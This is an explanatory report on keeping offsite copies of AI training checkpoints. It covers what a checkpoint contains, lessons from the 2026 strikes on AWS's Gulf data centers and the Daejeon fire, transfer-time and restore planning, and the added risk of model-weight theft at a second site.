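# Offsite copies of AI training checkpoints: surviving the loss of a site and the added risk of theft

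## What a checkpoint contains, and the two ways to lose a model

An AI training checkpoint is a saved copy of a model partway through its training, often many terabytes in size. Developers save checkpoints so that they lose only minutes or hours of computing, not the whole training run, when a machine breaks or software fails. A checkpoint stored in the same building as the training machines doesn't help if a fire or an attack destroys the building. Developers therefore need an offsite copy, far enough away that a single event is unlikely to destroy both. But this copy can be stolen, and because a checkpoint contains the model itself, anyone who obtains the copy and can read it has the model.

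### What a training run saves

A large language model is essentially a long list of numbers, called weights, and training sets their values. *GoCkpt* (2025), a paper on faster checkpointing, divides each training step into a forward pass, a backward pass and an update. In the forward pass, the model processes a batch of text with its current weights. The backward pass computes the gradient, which is how much a small change in each weight would change the model's error on that batch. The update then shifts each weight slightly to reduce the error. A large run repeats this cycle for weeks or months on thousands of chips to produce the final weights, and at that scale hardware fails often. *DataStates-LLM* (Maurya, Rafique and colleagues, 2026) cites the training of Meta's Llama 3 405B, which had a failure about every 2.8 hours over 54 days.

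Each update also depends on earlier ones. Most developers of language models use an update algorithm, or optimizer, from the Adam family, and Sun, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMTailor*, give its rule in simplified form:

new weight = old weight − learning rate × m / (√v + ε)

Here m is a running average of the recent gradients for that weight, v is a running average of their squares, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The learning rate sets the overall size of the step. The two averages build up over many steps and account for most of what engineers call the optimizer state. If a restart resets them to zero, the first new updates are based on only a few batches. Sun and colleagues warn that large spikes or noisy updates can follow.

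A checkpoint also holds some much smaller items. *ByteCheckpoint* (Wan, Han and colleagues, 2024) describes the system that ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, uses in production. The paper's list includes the state of the data loader (the program that feeds text to the model), the random-number generators, the step number and the learning-rate schedule.

| Part of the checkpoint | What it records | Necessary to run the model? | What happens to a resumed run without it |
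|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The numbers that make up the model | Yes | Training starts again from nothing |
| Optimizer state | Running averages for every weight | No | Spikes or noisy updates after the restart |
| Data position | Which samples the run has already read | No | The run repeats some data or skips some |
| Random-number state | Where the generators behind shuffling and similar choices stand | No | The run takes a different path |
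| Step number and schedule | How far the run has got and how large its steps should be | No | Steps of the wrong size |

The small items are easy to forget because a run will usually start without them. *CropCop* (2026) describes a plant-health model trained within the session limits of Kaggle, a hosted computing service. Its checkpoints recorded all of these items and more, so that an interrupted session could not silently become "a different experiment".

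With everything in place, a restart can be close to perfect. In tests for *SOLAR* (2026), a method that adjusts the learning rate during training, researchers multiplied the rate by eight, then rolled the run back to a saved state. The restored run followed the undisturbed one to within 3 parts in 10 million and read exactly the same training samples. Those models had at most 1 billion parameters, but Wan and colleagues show that a production-scale language model with 175 billion parameters resumed with exactly the loss (the measure of error) it had before the interruption when it restarted on the same arrangement of chips. When they changed the arrangement, in tests on a 13-billion-parameter model, they claim only that the loss curve continued smoothly. A developer who has lost a whole site will probably have to use whatever chips are available elsewhere, so a smooth continuation is more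 realistic than an exact match.

The weights alone are enough to run a model. ByteDance's evaluation jobs, which test a model's quality while its training continues, load only the model and run it on separate machines. Over six months, Wan and colleagues counted 19,844 times that such a job had to rearrange a checkpoint to fit its own chips, compared with 1,870 for resumed pre-training runs. The count excludes loads that needed no rearranging, but it suggests that people open checkpoints far more often to use the model than to rescue a run. Sun and colleagues note that training systems typically keep the weights in one consolidated file for this reason, while each chip writes its own fragment of the optimizer state.

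The optimizer files in a checkpoint normally include a copy of the model's weights, so a developer who sends only those files to a distant site is still sending something a thief could use as the model. For speed, the chips do most of their arithmetic with weights rounded to 16 bits. The optimizer keeps a second, 32-bit copy so that small updates are not lost in the rounding.

The optimizer state is also not quite as indispensable as the engineering papers suggest. Maurya and colleagues write that a developer cannot omit it when restarting training, but Sun and colleagues started from the public releases of Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 2.5-7B, which come without any optimizer state, and trained them further on medical texts. A copy of the weights alone therefore saves the model, and it probably saves most of the value of an unfinished run, though the restart would be rougher. It is harder to say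 how rough it would be in the middle of a frontier run.

### Replicas, backups and archives

A live replica is updated whenever the original changes. Large training runs contain replicas as a by-product of data parallelism, in which several groups of chips hold the same weights, work on different batches and pool their gradients before each update so that they stay identical. *A Survey of LLM × DATA* (Zhou, He and colleagues, 2025) treats recovery from these replicas as a separate technique from recovery from stored checkpoints. Recovery from a replica is fast because a neighboring group already has the numbers that a failed chip held. But a corrupt update reaches the replicas too, and the groups of chips usually share a building.

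A backup is a separate copy of the state at one moment, kept for restoring that state. An archive is a collection kept for the record. ByteDance's engineers, for example, keep every checkpoint file so that they can trace what happened in a run, and they move older files from fast solid-state drives to cheaper hard disks. An archive may well serve as a backup if nothing newer survives. It also contains many readable models, and the later ones are nearly as good as the finished model.

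Two measures describe how well a backup works. The recovery point is the moment captured by the latest usable copy, and the developer loses all training after it. The recovery time is the time from the loss until training runs again. Businesses normally use both terms for targets. *RPO*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency NIST, defines the recovery point objective as the moment to which an organization must be able to restore its data after an outage. TechTarget's *RPO vs RTO Key differences explained with examples* describes the two targets as limits on how old the data may be and how long the system may be down.

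Suppose a student writes a thesis on a laptop and copies it every Sunday evening to a drive at a relative's house. On Thursday evening the laptop falls into a lake. The recovery point is Sunday evening, so the student loses four days of writing. Buying another laptop and fetching the drive takes until Saturday evening, so the recovery time is two days. Copying the thesis every night would reduce only the amount of writing lost, and keeping a spare laptop would reduce only the recovery time.

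The same arithmetic applies to a training run. Suppose, for illustration, that a model of 1 trillion parameters trains for 100 days at $10 million a day. If the latest usable copy is a week old when the site burns down, the developer must repeat seven days of training at a cost of $70 million, however quickly a replacement site becomes available. A copy must be complete to be usable. The training code for *CropCop* wrote each checkpoint to a temporary file and moved it into place only when it was complete, so that a half-written file could never be mistaken for a valid one.

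### Destruction and theft

If no copy survives, the developer has to repeat the run. For the illustrative model, that means at most $1 billion and 100 days, if the site is lost on the last day of training. This limit assumes that the training data and code survive somewhere and that the developer can find other chips. Real runs of a few years ago cost less. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the American research organization RAND, quotes reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. The buildings and chips are a further loss, but no checkpoint could have replaced them. The delay may hurt the developer more than the computing bill if a competitor gets ahead. Even so, the loss falls mainly on the developer, its investors and its customers, and they can recover most of it with money and time.

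The harm from theft has no such limit. Once a stranger has the weights, the developer cannot take them back, and the stranger can make as many copies as they have storage for. RAND believes that a leading model has already been leaked irretrievably once, perhaps twice, citing news reports about Meta's language model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024. It lists only two things a thief needs to misuse stolen weights without restriction or monitoring. One is the computing power to run the model, at an estimated cost of less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). The other is the architecture, which specifies how the weights fit together, and RAND thinks a thief might infer it from the weights themselves. A stolen checkpoint makes this easier because its configuration files record details such as the number of layers.

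Who a theft harms depends on what the model can do. Stealing a mediocre model mostly hurts the developer commercially, and RAND leaves out models whose weights nobody considers critical to secure. For the most capable models, RAND cites public security, as well as the developer's property, as a reason to protect the weights. Their theft may harm people who never dealt with the developer and had no say in how many copies it kept.

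The same adversary may want to steal a model or destroy it. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) argues that states have strong incentives to acquire models that can automate AI research, or to prevent rivals from acquiring them. A state that cannot steal such a model may try to destroy it instead.

An attacker or an accident has to reach every copy of a model to destroy it, but a thief needs only one. A second copy in another city therefore makes total loss much less likely, but it also adds a building, staff and a network connection that someone must guard. The copies that would help the developer most, recent and complete ones from late in the run, are also the ones a thief would most want.

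How much a copy adds to the risk of theft depends on who is trying to steal it. RAND's scale of five security levels rates a system by the attackers it can stop. A system at SL1 can likely stop amateurs, SL2 professional but opportunistic attackers, SL3 criminal syndicates and insiders, and SL4 most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions. A system at SL5 could plausibly stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states. Thiergart and colleagues compare such an operation to the work of 1,000 experts over several years with a budget of up to $1 billion.

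Frontier laboratories publish very little about how many distant backups they keep, how old those copies are, or who can read them. Engineering papers give plenty of other details. Wan and colleagues, for example, report the capacity and bandwidth of ByteDance's storage system, but their section on storage describes no copy in another city. The security literature has mostly focused on theft rather than loss. RAND studies only theft and explicitly leaves availability out of scope. Its SL1 benchmark does list backup and recovery tools, but under the protection of assets other than weights, and its SL5 benchmark puts security well ahead of availability. Thiergart and colleagues do include availability in their objectives, but none of the ten families of controls in their first draft covers contingency planning, the family that includes backups in the NIST catalogue they build on. This omission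 may mean little, because they chose to begin with measures that take years to build and expect most controls from existing high-security baselines to apply as well.

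## What can destroy every copy at one site, and what a distant copy restores

A developer with four copies of a checkpoint can still lose them all in an afternoon if they depend on the same building or city. Data center operators plan for the loss of a building, and their plans usually work. But in 2026, a war in the Persian Gulf did more damage than Amazon Web Services (AWS), the leading cloud provider, had planned for, and some of its customers permanently lost data. The customers that reported outages were mostly banks, payment firms and software companies, not AI developers, but a checkpoint on the same disks would have been just as vulnerable.

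### The strikes on Amazon's Gulf data centers

AWS groups its data centers into regions and divides each region into at least three availability zones, each with its own power, cooling and network connections. Chan (2026) writes in *Iran's revenge* that the zones of one region lie within 100 kilometers (60 miles) of each other. Data crosses that distance with almost no delay, so a service can store everything in several zones at once and keep running when one fails.

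On 1 March 2026, days after the United States and Israel began attacking Iran, Iranian drones hit two AWS facilities in the United Arab Emirates, each in a different zone. Another drone landed near a facility in Bahrain and damaged it. The Uptime Institute, a data center advisory body, considers this the first confirmed military attack on a very large cloud provider, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*.

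The impacts caused only part of the damage. 404 Media's *Amazon data centers on fire after Iranian missile strikes on Dubai* quotes AWS's first account that objects hit one of the UAE buildings and created "sparks and fire". The fire department cut off mains power and the generators while it fought the fire. AWS later said that fire suppression had also caused water damage at some of the sites.

AWS designed S3, its main storage service, to survive the complete loss of one zone. According to a copy of the AWS log kept by Pingoru, an outage-monitoring service, in *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026), S3 ran normally after the first UAE zone lost power. When the second zone failed, customers had trouble reading and writing data. Christian (2026), in *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*, calls the strikes simultaneous, but *Major Service Disruption* (2026),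 a notice from the software company Securiti to its customers, describes an outage that spread from one zone to several overnight. A customer who reacted to the first failure therefore had less than a day to copy data out while S3 was still running normally.

AWS's estimates of the recovery time grew from hours to months, and in the end it gave up on part of the data.

| Date in 2026 | State of the two regions | What AWS expected |
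|---|---|---|
| 1 March | First UAE zone without power after a fire | Several hours to reconnect it |
| 2 March | Two UAE zones and one Bahrain zone down | At least a day |
| 30 April | UAE unreliable, Bahrain unavailable after the loss of a second zone | Several months |
| 15 September | Both regions still disrupted | No recovery of some data; next update on Bahrain in early 2027 |

The final statements, which Markovic (2026), in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*, dates to 15 September, differ between the two countries. In the UAE, AWS could not restore data held only in the zone it calls mec1-az2, the first to catch fire, but it was still working on the other two zones. In Bahrain, it could not restore anything held only in that region. Sentivel's *Is Amazon Web Services down?*, another copy of the AWS log, has the full text, in which AWS concedes that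 the damage in Bahrain "exceeded what our regional and multi-AZ services are designed to withstand". (AZ stands for availability zone.)

Either loss could have ended a training run. Developers usually put the chips in a training cluster close together because they exchange data constantly, so a checkpoint on the cluster's own disks is usually held in a single zone. Spreading the checkpoint across the zones of the Bahrain region would not have saved it. A checkpoint spread across the UAE region's zones may yet be recovered, but six months after the strikes AWS was still trying to recover the data it had stored across that region.

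Geo News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centres* (2026) quotes AWS as saying that most UAE customers had moved to other regions "by restoring backups or copying data that remained accessible". AWS said most Bahrain customers moved out between the first zone's failure in March and the second's in April. It did not say how many customers moved or how much data the others lost. Its account fits that of MongoDB, a database company that runs its service on AWS machines. MongoDB's *Impaired Cluster Operations* (2026) predicted on 2 March that customers with copies in unaffected places might notice little or nothing. By 1 April, the company was reporting "no recovery options" for data held only in Bahrain.

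Customers with a backup elsewhere needed nothing from the damaged sites, but those who hoped to copy data out needed time and working tools. In Bahrain, they had a little over three weeks before MongoDB warned, on 26 March, that customers could no longer modify their databases there. In the UAE, AWS admitted within days that its backup and migration tools were impaired. Customers could soon store and retrieve new files in S3, but full access to older files, which a developer would need after losing a site, depended on repairing the buildings, as Securiti relayed.

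AWS also suspended the automatic deletion of old backups. Many backup systems delete each copy after a fixed period, on the assumption that newer ones keep arriving. If a disaster stops a training run and the backup system deletes everything older than 14 days, the last good checkpoint disappears two weeks later, perhaps while the developer is still looking for chips.

AWS waived its usage charges in both regions for March, at an estimated cost of $150 million, according to *Amazon Stuck With Months of Repairs After Drone Strikes On Data Centers* (2026), Slashdot's repost of an Ars Technica report. The illustrative run, at $10 million a day, costs that much every 15 days. A refund of usage charges would fall far short of the cost of replacing a model late in its training. As Christian notes, customers are responsible for their own remote backups.

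### The Daejeon fire

An accident can do the same damage as a drone attack. On 26 September 2025, a lithium-ion battery caught fire while workers were moving batteries at a South Korean government data center in Daejeon. Hundreds of government services went offline, and the fire destroyed 96 computer systems. One of those systems was G-Drive, the online drive where civil servants kept their working files. The interior ministry put the loss at 858 terabytes.

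The ministry said most of the center's other systems had backups, some of them at other sites. G-Drive, the largest store of data, had none outside the center because, the ministry explained, its high-capacity, low-performance storage did not allow it. An archive of training checkpoints could easily end up in the same position, since 858 terabytes would hold only several dozen checkpoints of a trillion-parameter model. But a developer needs only one recent, complete checkpoint at another site to continue the run.

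### What counts as far enough

The value of a second site depends on how often the two sites fail together:

chance of losing both = chance of losing the first × chance of losing the second if the first is lost

The illustrative run has a 2% chance of losing its site. If the backup site has the same chance and the two losses are independent, the chance of losing both is 0.02 × 0.02, or 1 in 2,500. The real figure would be lower, because the developer could make a new copy after losing one. If a quarter of the events that destroy the training site also destroy the backup, the chance of losing both rises to 0.02 × 0.25, or 1 in 200, more than twelve times as high. The quarter is an assumption, but the example shows why a developer should look first for causes that could destroy both sites.

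Distance protects against many such causes, including fires, floods and most power failures. A short distance is enough to escape a building fire, but a war can reach much further. Drones damaged data centers in both the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain within about a day, although Dubai and Manama are nearly 500 kilometers apart. The software company Kong may have relied on a backup region within reach of the same war. On 3 March, it announced in *Major outage in Konnect Middle East region* (2026) that it had moved all its services to a "failover region in Middle East". On 2 April, it declared an indefinite outage of the same service. Kong did not name the failover region, but the dates would fit Bahrain.

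A second generator is not enough to give a copy separate power. AWS has redundant power supplies, but the firefighters in the UAE shut off the generators along with the mains. Two buildings on one campus may also share a substation, or need the same fire department's permission to switch the power back on.

Keeping a copy with a different cloud provider helps against failures that affect all of one provider's regions. Chan contrasts the strikes, which disrupted services mainly in the Gulf, with earlier software faults at AWS that caused outages around the world. A copy in another AWS region would survive a drone strike in Dubai, but a faulty update might still destroy it, as might an intruder who uses an administrator's password to delete files in every region. Changing the provider but not the area doesn't protect against a war. Morales reports in *Iranian missile blitz takes down AWS data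 centers in Bahrain and Dubai* that Iran also struck an Oracle data center in early April. Christian suggests changing both, by running the main systems on AWS in the Middle East and keeping emergency recovery on Microsoft's or Google's cloud in Europe.

The law can also prevent a move. Christian describes government agencies, banks and healthcare providers in the Gulf that could not legally send their data abroad and had to wait while local facilities were down. An AI developer could face a similar obstacle if export rules or a government contract covered the weights. It would need permission before an emergency, since any application would take longer than the gap between the first and second failures in the UAE. A copy abroad is also subject to another country's laws, and courts there may be able to demand access to it or stop it from leaving.

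Likely targets are the hardest of these to judge. *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps claimed the March strikes and said it had attacked Amazon for supporting the US military. The US military uses AWS to run an unclassified version of the AI model Claude, according to *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE*. The Guard Corps has also threatened Microsoft, Apple, Google and OpenAI's planned Stargate data center in the UAE. Tom's Hardware's *Amazon data center in Bahrain struck and destroyed by Iranian cruise missiles* (2026) reports that Iranian state media claimed in July that cruise missiles had "destroyed" the Bahrain site, but it reports no confirmation from Amazon.

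An attacker who chooses targets by owner or purpose may target two sites even if they are on different continents. A developer's own flagship data centers are therefore poor backup sites for each other against a hostile state. Chan quotes Mike Chapple, who teaches information technology at the University of Notre Dame, as saying that such massive buildings are hard to hide. But a checkpoint fits on a few drives, so it needs far less space than the cluster that made it. A small storage site in a quiet region attracts less attention, though it may also have fewer guards.

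### Resuming the run at another site

The surviving copy is only a set of files, and resuming training from it takes several steps. The developer first needs a cluster of accelerators, the specialized chips used for training, with fast connections between them. Chips similar to the old ones make the move easier. Chips with less memory force the developer to divide the model differently, and chips from another manufacturer may need rewritten code and may round numbers slightly differently.

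The team then fetches the checkpoint and decrypts it. The transfer time depends on the connection, and decryption requires a key that someone can still use after the first site is lost. To find damaged files, the team can compare each file's checksum, a short number computed from its contents, with the one it recorded when saving the file. A damaged file will almost certainly have a different checksum.

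The new cluster will rarely have the same number of chips in the same arrangement, so the software has to divide the checkpoint again. Suppose the old cluster split a table of weights with 16,384 columns across eight chips, each of which saved 2,048 columns. If the new cluster splits the table across four chips, each needs 4,096 columns and has to read two of the old files, along with the optimizer's averages for those columns. This works only if the checkpoint records where each fragment belongs in the whole table. Wan and colleagues' count suggests that ByteDance's engineers do this routinely.

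The team also has to preserve the batch size, which is the number of text samples used for each update. If the old cluster had 512 groups of chips that each processed 8 samples per step, a batch contained 4,096 samples. With 256 groups, each has to process 16 samples, if necessary in two rounds before the update. Otherwise, the batch size halves, and the old learning rate may be too high.

A checkpoint normally contains neither the training text nor the code, so both need their own distant copies. The text has to be in the same order as before, because a record that the run had reached sample 3 billion is useless if the text has been reshuffled. If the old data loader kept a separate position for each group of chips, the software also has to convert those positions for the new number of groups. The code needs the same library versions as before, or at least versions the team has tested.

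Finally, the team checks the model's loss. It can first run the restored model on a fixed set of texts, without any updates, and compare the loss with the value recorded before the disaster. A clear difference suggests damaged weights or a mistake in dividing them. If the results match but the loss climbs over the next few hundred training steps, the problem is more likely in the optimizer state, the learning rate or the data position. Both checks need records from the old run, so the team should copy those records with each checkpoint.

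### When only the weights survive

A developer might keep only the weights in the distant copy, because they take up much less space, or might find the optimizer files damaged. Either way, the restart is rougher because Adam's running averages must be reset. The usual version of Adam corrects these averages for their short history, so on the first update after a reset, m is the latest gradient and √v is the size of that gradient. Their ratio, m / √v, is therefore either +1 or −1, and every weight moves by the full learning rate in a direction set by a single batch.

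In a settled run, the gradients are mostly noise that varies from batch to batch. With the usual setting, m averages roughly the last ten batches, which cancels much of the noise. A typical step is then only about a quarter of the learning rate, so the first step after a reset is about four times the normal size. Changing a trillion weights by that much at once can undo some of what the model has learned.

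The standard remedy is to warm the run up again by restarting at a very low learning rate and raising it over hundreds or thousands of steps while the optimizer's averages refill. This slows progress for a while, and the loss may take time to return to its earlier path. If the surviving file holds only 16-bit weights, the run also loses the finer digits of the optimizer's 32-bit copy of the weights, though this probably matters little. The developer can usually work out the step number and learning rate from any surviving logs, and estimate the data position from the step number.

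All this is likely to set the run back by a small fraction of its length. An unlucky restart could still leave the training loss permanently a little higher than it would have been, and the developer would have no undisturbed run to compare it with.

### The wait for a second cluster

The slowest step is likely to be finding the chips. Careem, a Dubai-based ride and food delivery app, moved to other servers overnight, according to Slashdot's repost, but it could use ordinary servers, which cloud providers have in large numbers. A frontier training run needs thousands of connected accelerators for weeks, and their owners will usually have other work for them. Haranas quotes Justin Copie, chief executive of an AWS partner company, on the scarcity of AI computing capacity. Copie's business benefits when Amazon builds more, but the shortage is real enough that AWS had to limit how many new machines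 customers could start in the damaged UAE region.

Suppose the illustrative run loses its site at the end of day 80. Suppose also that the restart itself takes no time, and that half as many chips train at half the speed. The table shows when the run would finish, depending on the age of the latest copy and the wait for a second cluster.

| Latest copy | Wait for a second cluster | Training to repeat | Last day of the run |
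|---|---|---|---|
| One day old | 7 days | $10 million | Day 108 |
| One day old | 60 days | $10 million | Day 161 |
| One week old | 60 days | $70 million | Day 167 |
| One day old | 60 days, then half as many chips | $10 million | Day 182 |
| None | 60 days | $800 million | Day 240 |

An offsite copy greatly reduces the cost of losing a site and saves the developer from having to repeat the first 79 days of training, but it doesn't shorten the wait for a replacement cluster. Copying daily instead of weekly brings the finish forward by six days, while getting a cluster after one week instead of 60 days brings it forward by 53. A developer who cares mainly about the schedule should therefore arrange the second cluster in advance, for example through a contract that lets it take over capacity in an emergency. A large developer with several clusters could also stop other work at one of them,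 though its customers or researchers would lose the use of that cluster.

Waiting for repairs is a poor alternative. Eight weeks after the strikes, AWS still expected repairs to take several more months, and in September it put off its next update on Bahrain until the following year.

### Testing a restore

A developer finds out whether a backup works by restoring it. A successful upload shows only that the files sent have arrived. Other files may be missing, the code may no longer read the format, or the one engineer who knows how to restore the backup may have left.

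A basic test fetches the latest copy, checks the checksums and confirms that every fragment is there. A more demanding one loads the checkpoint on a different number of chips and runs the fixed set of texts. This needs only enough chips to hold the model and catches most errors in dividing the weights. To test the optimizer state and the data position as well, the team has to train for a few hundred steps from the copy and compare the loss with what the original run recorded over the same steps. An hour on a cluster as large as the original would cost the illustrative developer about $420,000, though a smaller cluster could take the same steps more slowly.

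The team should also test the restore as if the first site no longer existed. The failure of two zones in the UAE disrupted AWS's management console, the web page from which customers control their machines. A restore procedure that requires logging in to the old site, or fetching a password or a library from it, could pass every test while that site is running and then fail when the site is lost. The team can block all connections to the training site during a test to see what stops working. It should repeat the test whenever the code or the way the model is divided changes, and time each step so that it can base its estimate of the recovery time on measurements.

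### Readable weights at the second site

A distant copy can stay encrypted until someone uses it. With ordinary methods, resuming training requires decrypting the weights, because the chips can't compute with them otherwise. The second site then holds everything a thief wanted from the first, so it needs the same security. If a developer trains at a site that meets SL4 on RAND's scale and resumes at one that meets only SL2, professional attackers who could not have stolen the model before the disaster may be able to steal it afterward.

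A cluster found in a hurry probably won't already meet a high security standard. Many of the measures in Thiergart and colleagues' draft for SL5 take years to build, so a developer cannot add them during a 60-day search. The developer may have to choose between a longer delay and weaker protection while a competitor catches up and investors ask when the model will be ready. Preparing and inspecting the second site beforehand mostly avoids this choice, but the developer then pays for security it may never need. A full restore test raises the same issue on a smaller scale, since it also puts readable weights at another site, if only for an hour.

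A hostile state that could not break into a well-guarded training site might damage it and then try to steal the model from wherever the run resumed, if security there was weaker. No public case of this exists, and it would be a drastic way to steal a model. But a developer that expects such attacks has good reason to keep its second site's location secret and to have guards and network controls in place there before the weights arrive.

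The first site still needs protection. AWS wrote that it could not restore "access" to its customers' data, so some disks may have survived. A damaged building may contain drives with intact checkpoints while the alarms have no power and firefighters, repair crews and salvage workers are going in and out. The developer should keep guards there until it has removed or destroyed the drives, and should encrypt their contents from the start of the run.

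## How often a checkpoint can be sent to a distant site

The size of the checkpoint and the speed of the connection determine how recent the latest offsite copy can be. For the illustrative run, a full checkpoint is about 14 terabytes (TB), and a fast connection can carry it in less than half an hour. A daily copy is therefore easy to send, and it removes about 99% of the expected loss from the destruction of the site. Hourly copies are also possible, but they reduce the expected loss only slightly further.

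### The size of a checkpoint

The size of a checkpoint is roughly the number of parameters (individual weights) multiplied by the number of bytes saved for each one. *TierCheck* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on saving checkpoints at several distances from the chips, gives 14 bytes per parameter for a model trained with the Adam optimizer in the usual mix of 16-bit and 32-bit numbers.

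| Part | Bytes per parameter | Size for 1 trillion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit weights, for fast arithmetic | 2 | 2 TB |
| 32-bit weights, for precise updates | 4 | 4 TB |
| Running average of the gradients | 4 | 4 TB |
| Running average of their squares | 4 | 4 TB |
| Total | 14 | 14 TB |

The 16-bit weights are redundant, because software can recreate them by rounding the 32-bit ones. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) describes the training software for the open Olmo models, which saves only the other 12 bytes per parameter. Its checkpoint of a model with 166.7 billion parameters takes up 1,863 GiB (2.0 TB), almost exactly 12 bytes per parameter. The data position and other small items take up less than 0.04 GiB. The illustrative developer could likewise send 12 TB instead of 14 TB without making the resumed run any worse.

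That Olmo model is a mixture of experts, in which each token passes through only a few of many parallel subnetworks. Each token uses about 8.4 billion parameters, but the checkpoint has to contain all of them. The same software has also run a model with 1.2 trillion parameters and, for nine steps, one with 2.38 trillion. At 12 bytes per parameter, their checkpoints would be 14.4 TB and 28.6 TB. The illustrative run is therefore realistic but not extreme in size for 2026, and a checkpoint twice as large takes twice as long to send.

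Training in lower precision may not make a checkpoint much smaller. The Olmo software can do much of its arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, but it still keeps the weights and the optimizer's averages in 32 bits, so the checkpoint stays the same size. *Generalized Tensor Parallelism* (2026) describes software that converts low-precision weights back to 16 bits when it saves them. A checkpoint becomes much smaller only if the optimizer keeps its averages in fewer bits. With 8-bit averages and 32-bit weights, a checkpoint would need about 6 bytes per parameter.

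A developer can also leave out anything that training never changes. *FlashNext-RL* (2026), a study of further training for a model in the Qwen family, describes full checkpoints of 923 GB that omit a fixed table of numbers. An offsite backup could also omit the table if the distant site already has a copy.

### Transfer time

The time to send a copy follows from its size:

transfer time in seconds = 8 × bytes ÷ usable bits per second

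If 80% of a 100 gigabit-per-second (Gb/s) link is usable, sending a 14 TB checkpoint takes 8 × 14 trillion ÷ 80 billion = 1,400 seconds, or about 23 minutes. The 8 converts bytes to bits, because file sizes are usually given in bytes and network speeds in bits.

| What the developer sends | 1 Gb/s link | 10 Gb/s link | 100 Gb/s link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full checkpoint, 14 TB | 39 hours | 3.9 hours | 23 minutes |
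| Without the 16-bit weights, 12 TB | 33 hours | 3.3 hours | 20 minutes |
| 16-bit weights alone, 2 TB | 5.6 hours | 33 minutes | 200 seconds |

The 80% is an assumption, and a poorly configured transfer can fall far short of it. Light takes about 25 milliseconds to travel 5,000 kilometers through optical fiber, so a sender waits at least 50 milliseconds for confirmation that data has arrived. If a connection allows only 16 megabytes to be awaiting confirmation at a time, it can carry at most 320 megabytes a second, or about 2.6 Gb/s, however fast the link is. The developer would need more than 30 such connections in parallel to reach 80 Gb/s.

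The storage at both ends also has to keep up with 10 gigabytes a second. *BitSnap* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives 3.5 gigabytes a second as the top write speed of a common type of solid-state drive. The distant site would therefore need at least three of these drives writing at once, which is little hardware compared with a training cluster.

Transfer time limits how often a developer can send copies. A 100 Gb/s link can carry 61 full copies a day, and a 10 Gb/s link can carry six. Other traffic and any security cap on outbound data lower these numbers.

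### Local saves and background uploads

Training clusters save checkpoints far more often than they need to send them to a distant site, because machines fail far more often than whole sites are lost. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the company Reflection, describes a run on 6,144 chips that recovered from interruptions 103 times in 22 days, or about once every five hours. The median recovery took about ten minutes to reach the first new training step, and the run needed about another half hour to return to 90% of its usual speed.

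Larger clusters fail more often. *Leto* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2026) cites a projection of one failure every 14 minutes for a job on 131,072 chips. It also notes that many failures leave the hardware usable. Restarting on the same machines resolved 22.7% of failures across 19 large jobs at ByteDance, and 73% in a study of a 256-chip cluster. Fetching 14 TB from another city after each of these failures would waste a lot of time, so developers keep recent checkpoints close to the chips.

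*Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (An, Bi and colleagues, 2024) describes a cluster of 10,000 chips at the Chinese company DeepSeek that typically saved a local checkpoint every five minutes and finished each save within seconds. If the illustrative developer saved that often, it would need a link of about 470 Gb/s to send every checkpoint offsite. With daily copies, it would send only one local checkpoint in 288.

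A checkpoint can reach the distant site in three stages. First, each chip copies its share of the state into its machine's ordinary memory. The machines then write these copies to files in storage that the whole cluster shares. Finally, a separate program uploads the files from there while the chips continue training.

Training has to pause only during the first stage. *Anatomy of a Data Pipeline in Deep Learning Training* (2026) contrasts this with the older method, in which training waits until the files are in permanent storage. The newer method needs room in memory for every checkpoint still on its way to storage. Peng and colleagues tested a background saver on a single chip and cut the pause for a model with 3 billion parameters from 47.5 seconds to 4.1. Maurya and colleagues shorten the pause further by starting the next training step before the copy into memory is complete, which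 is safe because the weights don't change until the next update.

The upload should start from the shared storage, not from a single machine. The software in *FlashNext-RL* saves its 923 GB checkpoint to the training machine's own drive in about 70 seconds, and its developers accept losing the checkpoint if someone replaces the machine. That may be reasonable for a local save, but if an upload takes hours and its only source is lost halfway through, the developer has to start again with a newer checkpoint.

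Han and colleagues designed *TierCheck* to keep copies in three places, so that a nearby copy survives each kind of failure. One copy stays in the memory of the machine that made it and survives a software crash. Another goes to a neighboring machine's memory in case the first machine breaks, and a third goes to remote storage in case a whole rack of machines loses power. The system makes a full checkpoint every 50 training steps by default, and after every step in between it saves a compressed record of the gradients. To recover, it loads the latest full checkpoint and replays the recorded gradients through the optimizer.

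In tests with 20-billion-parameter models on 16 chips, *TierCheck* recovered in about 9 seconds from a software crash, 18 seconds from the loss of a machine and 24 to 26 seconds from the loss of the rack. Three older systems took between 33 and 64 seconds. Saving after every step slowed training of 40-billion-parameter models by 11% to 15% compared with training without checkpoints, and saving every five steps slowed the 20-billion-parameter models by at most 3.5%. The remote storage was on a 400 Gb/s network, and the tests did not include a second site. Recovery from another city would take much longer, but moving full checkpoints to more distant storage in the background would still work.

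*TierCheck*'s rule for deciding when a checkpoint is complete matters even more over a long distance. Each process uploads its own files and then writes a small marker. A coordinator publishes a final marker only after checking that all the others are present, and the recovery software ignores any checkpoint without a final marker. The system deletes older checkpoints only after the new one is complete.

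The developer should also check the contents of an offsite copy. The training site sends a list of all the files with their checksums, and the distant site recomputes each checksum from the data it received. It publishes the final marker only if every file is there and every checksum matches. Dividing the checkpoint into pieces of about a gigabyte reduces the amount of data that must be resent after an interruption. If the connection drops after 13,000 of 14,000 pieces, the sender has to transmit only the last 1,000.

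The distant site needs room for at least two full copies, or 28 TB, because it must keep the last complete copy until the next one finishes uploading. If the training site burns down on Wednesday while that day's copy is halfway through its upload, the developer will need Tuesday's copy. The cluster's cleanup program can also leave an upload incomplete by deleting a local checkpoint while the uploader is still reading it, so the uploader should be able to block the deletion of those files.

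### Sending only changes, and compression

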